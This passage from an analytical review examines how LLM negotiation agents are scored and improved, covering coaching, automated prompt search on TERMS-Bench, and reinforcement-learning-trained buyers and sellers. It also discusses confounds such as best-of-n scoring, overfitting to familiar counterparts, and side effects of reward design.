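Mangla and colleagues conclude that the buyer gains more from feedback than the seller, but the two utilities have very different scales. The buyer's utility is divided by its whole budget, about $1,050 on average, while the seller's is divided by the gap between asking price and floor, about $200. A $20 drop in price therefore raises the buyer's utility by about 0.02, while a $20 increase raises the seller's by about 0.10.

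Measured in raw utility, the buyer's gains look about five times too small relative to the seller's. This understatement works against the conclusion that buyers gain more, so it can't have produced that conclusion. A marginal rise in the seller's utility is worth very few dollars.

Percentages have the opposite problem if the buyer starts with less. Suppose that without coaching the buyer gets $30 of a $100 zone and the seller gets $70. Getting a price $15 better would be a 50% gain for the buyer but only 21% for the seller. The dollar change in price would be the simplest comparison, but Mangla and colleagues don't report it.

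NegotiationGym suggests that the buyer can try many counteroffers without risking the deal, while the floor price restricts the seller. The rules don't support this, because the budget restricts the buyer in the same way and both sides get zero if the talks fail. Perhaps the seller had less left to gain. Its utility can't average much above 0.5 unless buyers overspend, so a seller that already gets 0.4 without a coach could gain only about $20 more per laptop.

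In the balloon game, which measures both roles in dollars, two weaker models showed the reverse pattern. Fu and colleagues found that coaching improved their average price by $1.00 and $1.70 as sellers, but by only $0.20 and $0.50 as buyers. Two stronger models improved by $1.20 and $3.00 as buyers. Which role benefits more therefore seems to depend on the model and the game.

### Advice without the score

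A coach contributes both general knowledge of bargaining and a reaction to the score, and none of the four modes separates the two. NegotiationGym lacks a control in which the coach writes the same number of sentences without seeing the transcript or the utility.

Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they wrote ten suggestions for sellers in advance and gave the seller three at random, regardless of what had happened in the previous round. Averaged over three models, these suggestions raised the price by $1.22, compared with $1.20 for suggestions from a critic that had read the talks. They present the result as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback. It also suggests that reading the talks added little, at least after one round.

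Showing an agent its past scores may not be enough either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate the same sale 20 times. Before each negotiation, the agent's prompt listed the earlier prices and rewards and included an instruction to reflect and improve. Across 49 pairings of prompts, the agent's average reward was mostly about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five. However, the opponent also remembered the earlier negotiations, so both sides may have learned and canceled out each other's gains.

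### Comparing repeated attempts with first attempts

A score from a single attempt measures how an agent handles a new negotiation. A score after 20 coached negotiations, even if the formula is the same, also reflects practice with the same counterpart and kind of product.

Extra attempts can raise a score without any learning if the evaluator keeps the best one. Suppose a buyer's share of the zone is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average share is 0.50 on one attempt, but the best of five averages 0.83 and the best of twenty 0.95. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect outside negotiation in *VRL-Bench*. On 100 questions from the HotPotQA benchmark, an agent solved 36% on the first attempt and 50% within five, although it carried nothing over between attempts. When it could read its own notes on its failures, it solved 49%.

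Mangla and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over their negotiations, but an average can rise for reasons other than feedback. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) had agents negotiate tariffs and trade on behalf of simulated countries, and scored them on the health of those countries' economies. Over 20 episodes, the score of an agent that kept lessons from earlier outcomes rose from 58.2 to 73.2, but the score of a version that kept nothing between episodes also rose, from 58.4 to 65.2.

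The forgetful agent can't have learned from one episode to the next, so its gain may have come from easier later episodes, or from luck, since each agent had only three runs. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute 15 points to the feedback, but comparison with this control suggests about 8. NegotiationGym's uncoached mode can also serve as a control, as long as all modes use the same laptops.

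Real learning does happen in other tasks. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks. Its average score was 43.0 when it could build on its earlier work, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best.

A fair comparison would give the coached and uncoached agents the same number of attempts and score both by the same measure, whether the average, the last or the best result. Bai and colleagues also have every method share the same first attempt, so that none benefits from a luckier start. After the last coached negotiation, the evaluator would freeze the prompt and test both agents once on new sales, under the same limits.

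Those sales should involve new counterparts. Every seller in the laptop experiment ran on GPT-4o, so a coached buyer may have learned only what works on GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues prove that no single strategy is best against every possible opponent in their games. Their own method, which simulates the opponent's replies before making an offer, still improved results against Claude, Qwen and Llama models. That shows the method can adapt to a new opponent, but not that lessons learned against one opponent work on another.

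The products should be new too, with different price ranges. NegotiationGym changes the limits for each laptop, but the seller's floor is always $100 to $300 below the asking price. A buyer could learn how far these sellers usually come down and do better on the next laptop, but that would help little with a car or with a seller whose asking price is already close to its floor.

The evaluator should still report first attempts separately, as *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) does for agents that learn while they work. In one of its tests on web tasks, the learning method StepLearn was 0.7 percentage points behind a rival in the first round and 5.8 points ahead by the fifth. Someone selling a single laptop would care about the first-round result, while a shop that sells laptops every day would care more about the fifth.

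## Searching for a prompt that raises the score: TERMS-Bench

An automated prompt search can add, delete and rewrite advice, whereas the coach in NegotiationGym can only add it. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran such a search for GPT-5 on TERMS-Bench, which they released in May 2026. In separate experiments, they gave agents information about the counterpart. Comparing the results helps distinguish the benefit of knowing how a negotiation is scored from that of knowing about the counterpart.

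### A counterpart made of formulas

The agent haggles with the program introduced earlier over a single price between $0 and $100. The program's hidden traits are its reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never accepts a price worse than its reservation value. It is more likely to accept any other offer when the offer is better, when its urgency is higher and when the talks are further along. The chance also depends on how quickly the agent has been conceding.

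If the program is the seller, it makes counteroffers by the rule

new price = old price − λ × (old price − floor) + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. An urgent or conciliatory seller has a larger λ, and a big concession from the agent makes λ smaller, so the program takes advantage of a buyer that gives in quickly. With a floor of $35, an asking price of $75 and a λ of 0.2, the seller comes down to about $67. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but has no influence on its prices or decisions.

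Zhang and colleagues use six versions of the program. Four differ in whether the program reacts more to its own traits or to the agent's recent offers, and in whether its messages reveal its stance. The fifth adds noise to prices and messages, and the sixth bargains aggressively. Each version appears in three kinds of scenario: ordinary talks where a deal is possible, talks where the program is under more time pressure, and talks where no price suits both sides. Every agent plays 100 episodes of each combination, for a total of 1,800.

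### Deal rate times surplus per deal

The main measure is surplus efficiency, the agent's average share of the zone of possible agreement over the 1,200 episodes where a deal is possible. Failed talks count as zero, so the measure splits into two factors:

surplus efficiency = deal rate × average share per deal

The table shows the three fixed-concession baselines and some of the thirteen models. Each baseline is a program that moves a fixed share of the remaining distance to its own reservation value with each offer: 1%, 10% or 30%.

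| Agent | Deal rate | Share per deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Fixed 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Fixed 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Fixed 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

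Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both close just over 99% of possible deals, so nearly all the difference between them comes from price. GLM-5.1 gets the best prices of any model but finishes second because it loses more deals. It closes every possible deal as a buyer but only 90% as a seller.

All three fixed rules beat GPT-4o-mini and lose to the other twelve models. Oddly, the most generous rule does best. The counterpart almost never accepts an offer from the 1% rule, so nearly all of that rule's deals come from accepting the counterpart's price, which is seldom good. In most deals the stronger language models make, the counterpart accepts their offer.

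GPT-4o-mini's deal rate is low because it walks away from negotiations. It failed to close 574 of the 1,200 possible deals, and it ended the talks every time. In one example, it was selling with a minimum price of $30.90 to a buyer who would have paid up to $51.60. It opened at $90 and quit after a single counteroffer.

Looking only at closed deals would hide this. Zhang and colleagues also ran 192 scenarios in which the agent buys stock for resale. GPT-4o-mini's average margin on closed deals was 26.6%, about the same as the 1% rule's 26.1%. But it earned $19,786 in total, compared with $37,111 for the 1% rule, $48,776 for the 30% rule and $68,592 for Claude Opus 4.6.

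### The goal in the prompt

In the main text of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as having only a reservation value, with the rest of its behavior left to emerge in the talks. But the prompt in their appendix also defines the buyer's utility as the reservation value minus the price, or zero without a deal, and instructs the buyer to maximize expected utility. It includes bargaining advice, such as conceding gradually and not opening too close to the limit. In each round, the agent also receives the exact utility of accepting the current offer. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, every model receives the same system prompt.

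This is still baseline evaluation, and a fairer baseline than AgoraBench's ReAct buyer, whose prompt lacked such a goal.

Maximizing dollars is close to maximizing surplus efficiency, but the two can conflict. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $60 can make one final offer, and the seller will accept anything at or above its floor, which is equally likely to be $50 or $20. Offering $50 always succeeds and gains $10. Offering $20 succeeds half the time and gains $40 when it does, for an average gain of $20, so a buyer maximizing dollars should offer $20. But the $50 offer captures the whole zone if the floor is $50 and a quarter of it if the floor is $20, for an average share of 0.63, while the $20 offer averages 0.50. A buyer told the scoring rule and maximizing only its score would therefore offer $50. Half of the zones in TERMS-Bench are between $17 and $32 wide, so the conflict is usually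 milder than in this example.

### How the search worked

Zhang and colleagues wanted to test the objection that better prompts would saturate the benchmark, meaning that they would push scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark could no longer tell good negotiators apart. They used GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts by having a language model reflect on results. The normal prompt stayed fixed, and GEPA could change only a strategy text added to it. Each cycle had four steps:

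1. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, negotiated 18 of the 72 training episodes. The counterpart sent prices but no messages.
2. The evaluation program gave each episode a score.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the agent's limit, the allowed price range, both sides' offers, any broken rules and the score.
4. Claude wrote a new version of the strategy text for GPT-5 to try.

The researchers then took the best text the search had found. GPT-5 itself stayed the same, whereas training it on the reward would have changed it.

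TERMS-Bench normally reports its measures separately, but a search needs a single number to improve, so Zhang and colleagues built one. When a deal was possible, the score was the agent's share of the zone. When no deal was possible, the score was 1 for walking away and 0 otherwise. They subtracted 0.5 for a critical violation, such as offering a price beyond the agent's own limit.

The starting text had three rules. The agent should open at least 20% away from its reservation value. It should concede in small, shrinking steps, each no more than 30% of the distance to the counterpart's last offer. If the counterpart's price was still unacceptable in the second-to-last round, the agent should prefer walking away to accepting a loss.

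The text that came out of the search runs to about two pages and keeps all of this advice in some form. Its main additions are specific numbers:

- A buyer should open at about $20 and a seller at about $80.
- The agent should immediately accept a first offer worth more than 50% of the maximum possible utility, and make a counteroffer if it is worth less than 35–40%.
- In later rounds, concessions should shrink to between 0.5% and 2% of the price range.
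- When the agent opens, it should aim for a price that would give it 60–80% of the maximum or more.

The new text also gives the agent much of the scoring rule. It sets the goal of maximizing the score, describes that score as utility relative to the maximum possible, and adds that "correctly identifying a no-deal scenario scores 1.0". Any gain could therefore come from better tactics, from knowing the scoring rule, or from both.

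GPT-5 can't apply some of the new rules exactly. The maximum possible utility depends on the counterpart's reservation value, which GPT-5 doesn't know, so it has to guess. The buyer with the MERIT formula similarly had to guess the seller's cost.

The text also advises the agent on its messages, such as mentioning a limited budget or sounding firm near the end. This advice probably did not raise the score, because the counterpart's formula for accepting an offer has no term for what the agent writes. The text specifies a plain-text reply format that conflicts with the structured format in the fixed prompt. This conflict may be why critical violations rose from 0.33% to 0.94% of the test episodes (from about 6 to about 17), though Zhang and colleagues treat numbers this small as noise.

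### Better prices and fewer deals

The final test used 1,800 episodes that had played no part in the search.

| | Starting text | Evolved text | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 144 validation episodes | 0.668 | 0.735 | about 0.94 |
| Score on 1,800 test episodes | 0.674 | 0.776 | about 0.94 |
| Estimated surplus efficiency | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Estimated deal rate where a deal is possible | 99% | 89% | 99% |
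| Estimated share per deal | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The evolved text closed 25% of the gap to the reference policy on the validation episodes and 38% on the test episodes. The reference scores in the table follow from those percentages.

The scores are not comparable with the surplus efficiencies reported earlier, because in a third of the episodes no deal is possible and the model can score a full point by walking away. The last three rows are estimates that remove this effect by assuming that every such episode in the test scored 1 under both texts. This assumption seems about right, since otherwise GPT-5 would have needed implausibly good prices in the remaining episodes to reach 0.674.

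By these estimates, GPT-5's share of the zone per deal rose from about half to three-quarters, while it lost about one possible deal in ten. It probably lost those deals because it asked for more. Zhang and colleagues explain that the search taught the agent to walk away from marginal deals, but walking away from an acceptable price scores zero, so that can't raise the score by itself.

The agent's owner would probably welcome this tradeoff, but the two sides together are worse off. The agent's share of the available surplus rose by about 15 percentage points, while the counterpart's fell by about 25. The other 10 points were lost in talks that failed. The deal rate also fell, and it can serve as a held-out metric because it was not part of the reward.

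### The same six counterparts

The test episodes were new, but they used the same six versions of the counterpart program as the training and validation episodes. The results are good evidence that the text didn't simply fit the 72 training episodes, but they don't show whether it would work on a new kind of counterpart.

The search could also have given Claude more information about these counterparts than an agent normally has. Zhang and colleagues meant to show Claude only information the agent would have when negotiating, so that it would propose only strategies the agent could carry out. The score is an exception, because it depends on the counterpart's reservation value. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $60 pays $50 and scores 0.5. Its gain of $10 is half of the zone, so the zone is $20 wide and the seller's floor is $40. After enough such episodes, Claude could have worked out how far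 these counterparts usually come down. The evolved text doesn't include such a figure, but its opening prices might reflect one.

Those opening prices would fail in another version of TERMS-Bench. Zhang and colleagues also tested eleven models on scenarios based on Amazon price histories for 831 products. The models ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the allowed price range was much wider, with a median of $1,694, and reservation values typically lay only about 7% of the way up it. The evolved text has a buyer open about 20% of the way up the range, which for a typical Amazon product would be nearly three times the buyer's limit. GPT-5 might notice and ignore the rule, since the fixed prompt warns against paying more than the limit, but the advice is still closely fitted to a scale of $0 to $100.

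A better test would run the search against four versions of the counterpart and use the other two for the final comparison. The evaluator could also try the evolved prompt against a language model or a person.

### Whether better prompts would saturate the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores on the benchmark still have plenty of room to improve, even with the best prompt optimizers. Their experiment shows only that one search with 72 training episodes did not saturate the benchmark for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. A longer search or a stronger model might get further.

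The reference policy also sets a generous upper limit, because it knows the formulas behind the counterpart's behavior and an ordinary agent doesn't. Zhang and colleagues describe it in one place as acting on exact probabilities for the hidden traits and in another as having full information, but it knows the formulas in either case. A prompt that reveals nothing about the counterpart may therefore be unable to close part of the remaining gap. To measure how much a better prompt could still raise the score, an evaluator would need to know the best possible score for an agent with only the ordinary information.

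Uneven prompt tuning may be a bigger concern than saturation. By the estimates above, a tuned prompt raised GPT-5's surplus efficiency from 0.51 to 0.66. In the main results, 0.51 would have ranked below every model except GPT-4o-mini, and 0.66 would have been about level with Claude Opus 4.7 in third place. The conditions were not identical, and the other models might improve just as much with tuned prompts. But if only one developer tuned its prompt, readers could learn little about the models from the ranking.

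### Three reasons for falling short

The main information experiment is the three-way comparison described earlier, in which the agent has the ordinary prompt, exact probabilities for the counterpart's traits, or the traits themselves. If U is the average utility under each condition, Zhang and colleagues split the gap to the reference policy into three parts:

U(reference) − U(ordinary) = [U(probabilities) − U(ordinary)] + [U(traits) − U(probabilities)] + [U(reference) − U(traits)]

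TERMS-Bench splits the gap into inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is the gain from replacing the agent's own guesses with the best possible ones. Uncertainty is the further gain from knowing the actual traits. Control is the gap that remains between the agent and the reference when the agent knows the traits.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
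| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The parts add up to 100%, and the −31% and 8% come from subtraction. Claude Opus 4.7's control figure is negative because the model beat the reference once it was given the traits.

The percentages refer to gaps of very different sizes. In the main experiment, the reference policy averaged $15.00 per episode, Claude Opus 4.7 $11.09 and GPT-4o-mini $3.37. If the gaps were similar here, having the exact probabilities raised Claude's average by about four cents per episode.

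An agent can have a small inference figure even if it guessed the traits poorly. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's best guess at the counterpart's stance was right only 46% of the time, with three stances to choose from. The exact probabilities should have improved on its guesses, but Claude did not use them to get better prices. Similarly, Grok 4.20 judged its counterparts more accurately than any of the other twelve models but ranked only ninth in surplus efficiency.

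### When more information lowers the score

GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the exact probabilities than without them, which is why its figure is −6%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, where they added information about the counterpart to the prompt in stages, with 720 episodes at each stage. The table gives the surplus efficiencies when the counterpart sent no messages.

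| Information in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The counterpart's formulas | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Also which of the six versions it is | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its reservation value | 0.967 | 0.182 |

GPT-5 gained 0.08 from everything except the reservation value, and another 0.33 from the reservation value. An agent that knows the reservation value hardly needs to bargain, so Zhang and colleagues treat 0.967 as a ceiling on what is achievable rather than a measure of skill.

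GPT-4o-mini never did better with extra information than without it. At the last stage, it could report the counterpart's traits almost perfectly but still captured only 18% of the surplus. The long description may have distracted it. But it also tends to quit after one counteroffer, and facts about the counterpart won't fix that.

Stronger models can also do worse with extra information when it comes through conversation. The six counterparts include two pairs in which both members follow the same pricing rules, but only one sends messages that reveal its stance. All thirteen models captured less from the counterparts whose messages revealed their stance. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead the models to concede too much. When they removed all messages, Claude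 Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each gained about 0.04 in share per deal.

### Knowing the score and knowing the counterpart

The evolved text raised GPT-5's estimated surplus efficiency by about 0.15. That is more than the gain from the counterpart's formulas, version, urgency and stance combined, but much less than the gain from the full set of traits. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different episodes and perhaps different reasoning settings. With the evolved text, GPT-5 still scored about 0.30 lower than when it had the reservation value.

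A strategy text can help in every later negotiation with similar counterparts, while a seller's floor is useful only with that seller, and the buyer's agent would rarely have it in a real sale. A company could therefore expect some benefit from tuning its agent on past scores, but it couldn't count on the gains that came from revealing the traits.

They are not fully separate here, because the score gave the search indirect information about the counterparts' limits. An evaluator could measure the overlap by testing GPT-5 with each text, once with the traits hidden and once with them revealed. Zhang and colleagues did not run this combination. If the evolved text works mainly by making up for missing information about the counterpart, its benefit should vanish once GPT-5 knows the floor, and the text might even do harm. A buyer with a limit of $60 that knows the seller will go down to $35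 has no reason to accept a first offer of $45. But that offer is worth 60% of the maximum, and the evolved text would have the buyer take it.

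## Training the negotiator on the score itself

The prompt search on TERMS-Bench rewrote the text that GPT-5 read but did not change the model. Researchers can also change the model by training it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers its behavior depends on, so that behavior that scored well becomes more likely. A trained agent can therefore pursue a score that never appears in its prompt.

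### Untrained sellers that know the formula

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) measured how well language models sell without such training. The seller offers a simulated buyer a fixed bundle of options for a Mercedes sedan, such as leather upholstery and better headlamps, and has up to five rounds to agree on a price. The seller sees the bundle's retail price, its own cost (half the retail price) and a few facts about the buyer, such as age and income band. It doesn't see the most the buyer would pay. Each seller played the same 7,500 episodes.

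| Seller | Deal rate | Average profit | Profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

The concession rule is a short program that opens at 2.2 times the retail price and comes down in equal steps to 1.1 times. It earned more than twice as much as the best language model.

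The prompt tells the models to maximize expected profit, defines profit as price minus cost, and warns against optimizing "only for immediate acceptance". The main score is average profit, with failed talks counted as zero, so the prompt gave them nearly the whole scoring rule. Even so, almost all their negotiations ended in the first round. Lei also tried a longer prompt with an explicit warning that a high deal rate isn't enough, and DeepSeek's average profit fell to $4,143.

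The models may have misjudged the market rather than bargained badly. If every option is equally likely, the average bundle retails for about $13,700 and costs the seller about $6,850. DeepSeek's profit per deal then implies a price almost exactly at retail, while the concession rule's profit implies about $27,000. The simulated buyers often pay double the retail price for options such as headlamps and leather, which few real car buyers would do. The random seller benefits from this too, because it picks prices between about $3,800 and $60,000.

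The longer prompt describes the retail figure as a reference price, which might have led DeepSeek to stay closer to it. Both prompts include a sample reply that presents $5,200 as a profitable offer, although the average bundle costs more than that. A seller that could practice on these buyers would soon learn that they pay far more.

### Learning from a computed reward

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller that kind of practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the results. The seller has one item and talks privately with each of three possible buyers. It can send seven messages in total, at most three to any one buyer, so it can't bargain at length with all of them. The buyers, in random order, can pay 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. All three have to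 open at 25–30% of the list price, so the seller can learn almost nothing about their budgets from their first bids.

The reward for a sale is

(price − cost) / (list price − cost)

with a maximum of 1. Ending without a sale earns 0. The reward is −1 if the seller offers a price below its cost, breaks the reply format or writes to a buyer who is no longer available.

The seller is Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and training works like this:

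1. The seller negotiates the sale of the same product eight times.
2. A program computes the reward for each attempt from the final price.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, making the replies from the better attempts more likely and those from the worse attempts less likely.
4. The seller moves on to other products, for 72 rounds of updates in all.

The buyers don't learn during this process. They run on a version of Qwen3-30B that the same researchers had already trained to buy cheaply in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Training used 802 Amazon products, and the tests used 128 others.

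The seller first learned to avoid the largest penalty. At first it offered prices below cost in about a quarter of episodes, but it had almost stopped by the twelfth update. By the thirtieth, it had raised its deal rate from 46% to 62%, but it was still selling close to cost. It learned to hold out for higher prices only after that. Its average share of the surplus per sale rose from about 0.15 to 0.68, and the proportion of its sales that went to the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%.

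In one test, the item was a stroller caddy with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller wrote to only one buyer and accepted $19.00, for a reward of 0.015. The trained seller asked all three buyers for the full list price and sold to the only one who was raising their bid, for $32.50 and a reward of 0.847. The middle buyer had a budget of $25.83, so a sale to that buyer could have earned at most 0.44.

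### What the untrained rivals knew

As with surplus efficiency on TERMS-Bench, the average reward of a seller that breaks no rules is its deal rate times its average share per sale. The trained seller reached a deal in 82.8% of its negotiations at an average share of 0.700, which gives 0.580. The strongest closed model in the comparison, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, reached a deal in 68.0% at an average share of 0.181, which gives 0.123.

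A seller scores low if it is good only at closing deals or only at capturing surplus. One that closes 90% of its negotiations but gets 10% of the surplus in those deals averages 0.09, while one that achieves 50% on both averages 0.25. The language models in PrefBench are close to the first case.

The untrained rivals almost certainly knew how this reward was calculated. The published seller prompt gives the formula, the zero for no sale and the penalty of −1, and it tells the seller to maximize expected reward. Liu and colleagues publish no other seller prompt and say that every rival played in the same environment. The trained seller's lead therefore probably doesn't come from knowing the goal.

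Knowledge of the market might explain some of it. In every training episode, exactly one buyer could afford the full list price, which isn't stated in the prompt. A seller that knows this should ask every buyer for the list price and wait to see who moves toward it. GPT-5.1 wrote to 2.94 of the three buyers on average, but only 38% of its sales went to the richest one, not much more than the third expected from picking at random.

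An evaluator could separate bargaining skill from market knowledge by adding the three budget ranges to GPT-5.1's prompt. If its reward rose to nearly 0.58, the training would mostly have taught facts about these buyers. Testing both models with and without the reward formula in their prompts would show how much disclosing the formula helps. Disclosure might help the trained seller very little, since its weights already reflect the reward.

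Comparisons with weaker models partly reflect those models' mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B offered a price below cost in 36% of episodes, despite the stated penalty, which accounts for most of its average reward of −0.468. GPT-5.1 never offered a price below cost, so it is the more informative comparison.

### Unfamiliar buyers

To test whether the seller had learned more than the patterns of one market, Liu and colleagues changed several conditions at once. There were now five buyers and nine messages. Each buyer's budget could be anywhere from 40% to 115% of the list price, and buyers could open with any bid. The buyers came from three points in the earlier buyer-training run.

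| Seller | Familiar market: reward (deal rate, share per sale) | Changed market: reward (deal rate, share per sale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.580 (82.8%, 0.700) | 0.540 (70.7%, 0.770) |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 (68.0%, 0.181) | 0.400 (95.1%, 0.421) |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | −0.151 (35.5%, 0.048) | 0.059 (73.7%, 0.186) |

The trained seller still did best, but its lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 0.457 to 0.140, mostly because the new market was much easier for GPT-5.1. The richest buyer now made the highest opening bid 64% of the time, up from 32%, so a seller could often find the right buyer just by following the bids.

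The trained seller also closed fewer sales than GPT-5.1 in the changed market, although it had closed more in the familiar one. It may have been holding out for prices that nobody could pay. Each of the five buyers has a one-in-five chance of affording the list price, so in about a third of these markets none of them can, which never happened in training.

These buyers are also fairly familiar to the seller, since all three versions come from the same training run and one is the exact buyer the seller practiced against. The result is decent evidence that the seller can handle different budgets and more buyers, but it can't show how the seller would do against another company's model or a person.

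The earlier buyer-training study includes a more demanding test. On new products with the familiar kind of seller, the trained buyer's reward was 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 as buyer. When the seller was GPT-5.4, which the trained buyer had never faced, the reported rewards were 0.408 for the trained buyer and 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as buyer. The trained buyer closed only 75% of those negotiations, while GPT-5.4 as buyer closed 91%.

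The second pair of rewards is identical to the reported shares of surplus per deal, which can't be right if some talks failed and earned nothing. If the figures are shares per deal, the average rewards were about 0.31 and 0.17. The trained buyer has a large advantage either way. However, the buyer's prompt in that study set the goal of getting the lowest possible price but didn't include the reward formula, so this comparison mixes bargaining skill with knowledge of the score.

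In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used more varied counterparts. They trained sellers of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters, to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers and were tested against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The score is the seller's own utility, scaled from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there is no deal.

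Training raised the average score, but by much less than in the multi-buyer study. With the same training settings for every size, the score rose by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Larger weight adjustments at each step helped the small models, and the best gain for any seller was 0.089. A 12-billion-parameter seller trained this way scored 0.601, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.515 and GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.504 in the same role. But it had scored 0.525 before training, which was already higher than both.

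One of the smallest sellers was trained with adjustments ten times the usual size. Its average score rose by 0.050, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude. For the other sellers of that size, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.08. Terra belongs to the same family as the training buyers, so an evaluator who had tested only against Terra would have overestimated how well the training transferred. Fragments of this seller's formatted offers had also started appearing in 92% of its messages.

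Transfer to a new subject was weaker. Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car sales out of the training, and only two of the eight trained sellers showed a clear gain on them. With 128 negotiations per seller, the test could easily have missed small improvements.

The two largest sellers opened differently after training. Before training, sellers named specific terms in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. Afterwards, these two did so in 77% and nearly 100%, typically asking for six or more terms at once. Tabacof and Joglekar picked out this behavior after seeing the results and don't claim that it caused the gain.

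### Holding out and closing

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that training on a score can also undo something useful. This is very probably the Yale study of 15,000 simulated negotiations that Newsroom America reported without naming the paper. Five models bargained with one another and with copies of themselves over 600 products, a third of which had no price that suited both sides. Each agent's prompt contained its own utility formula and advice on tactics such as opening aggressively.

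OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. Where a deal was possible, it closed 98% of the time as buyer and 96% as seller, and it captured 47% and 77% of the zone of possible agreement in those deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded faster than they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and had the lowest share (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%).

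Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, much as the fine-tuned buyer in AgoraBench had learned from dialogues that people preferred. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 in reinforcement learning. The maximum reward was 2.5 points, with up to 1 point for the share of the zone and the rest for working commands and consistent offers.

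Imitation raised the models' share per deal by 15 to 40 percentage points, and reinforcement learning brought it back to about where it started. Deal rates mostly fell with imitation and rose with reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model to hold out for good terms, while reinforcement learning teaches it to close deals.

The second stage still gave the 14B seller its best overall result. The last column of the table multiplies the deal rate by the share per deal, as Bergemann and colleagues do when they rank the five larger models. They report the seller's share after imitation separately for each price range, and it was never above 68%. The seller trained against GPT-4.1 but not o3-mini.

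| 14B seller | Deal rate (GPT-4.1, o3-mini) | Share per deal (GPT-4.1, o3-mini) | Overall (GPT-4.1, o3-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3%, 94.5% | 39.4%, 33.2% | 0.38, 0.31 |
| After imitation | 49.3%, 41.0% | At most 68% | At most 0.34, 0.28 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0%, 95.5% | 40.2%, 37.8% | 0.40, 0.36 |

After imitation, this seller got good prices but lost more than half of its possible sales. For the 8B buyer, imitation was clearly better. It raised the buyer's deal rate against GPT-4.1 from 53.5% to 69.8% and its share per deal from 22.4% to 40.8%, so its overall result rose from 0.12 to 0.28. Reinforcement learning then cut the buyer's share per deal to 20.4%.

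Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gives nothing for walking away and something for almost any deal. This can't fully explain the lower shares, because Liu and colleagues' multi-buyer study also gave zero for failed talks, and its seller learned to ask for much more. Other differences between the studies could matter. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Bergemann and colleagues added points for things other than price and penalized the model for moving far from the behavior it had learned by imitation.

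The reward does explain a more serious side effect, which is that reinforcement learning made the seller more likely to agree to a deal when no price suited both sides. A sale at a loss earned the same zero for utility as walking away, so nothing in the reward discouraged it. In these negotiations, the 8B seller made a deal with o3-mini 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. With Liu and colleagues' penalty of −1 for offers below cost, the trained seller made no such offers in the tests.

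### Bluffing

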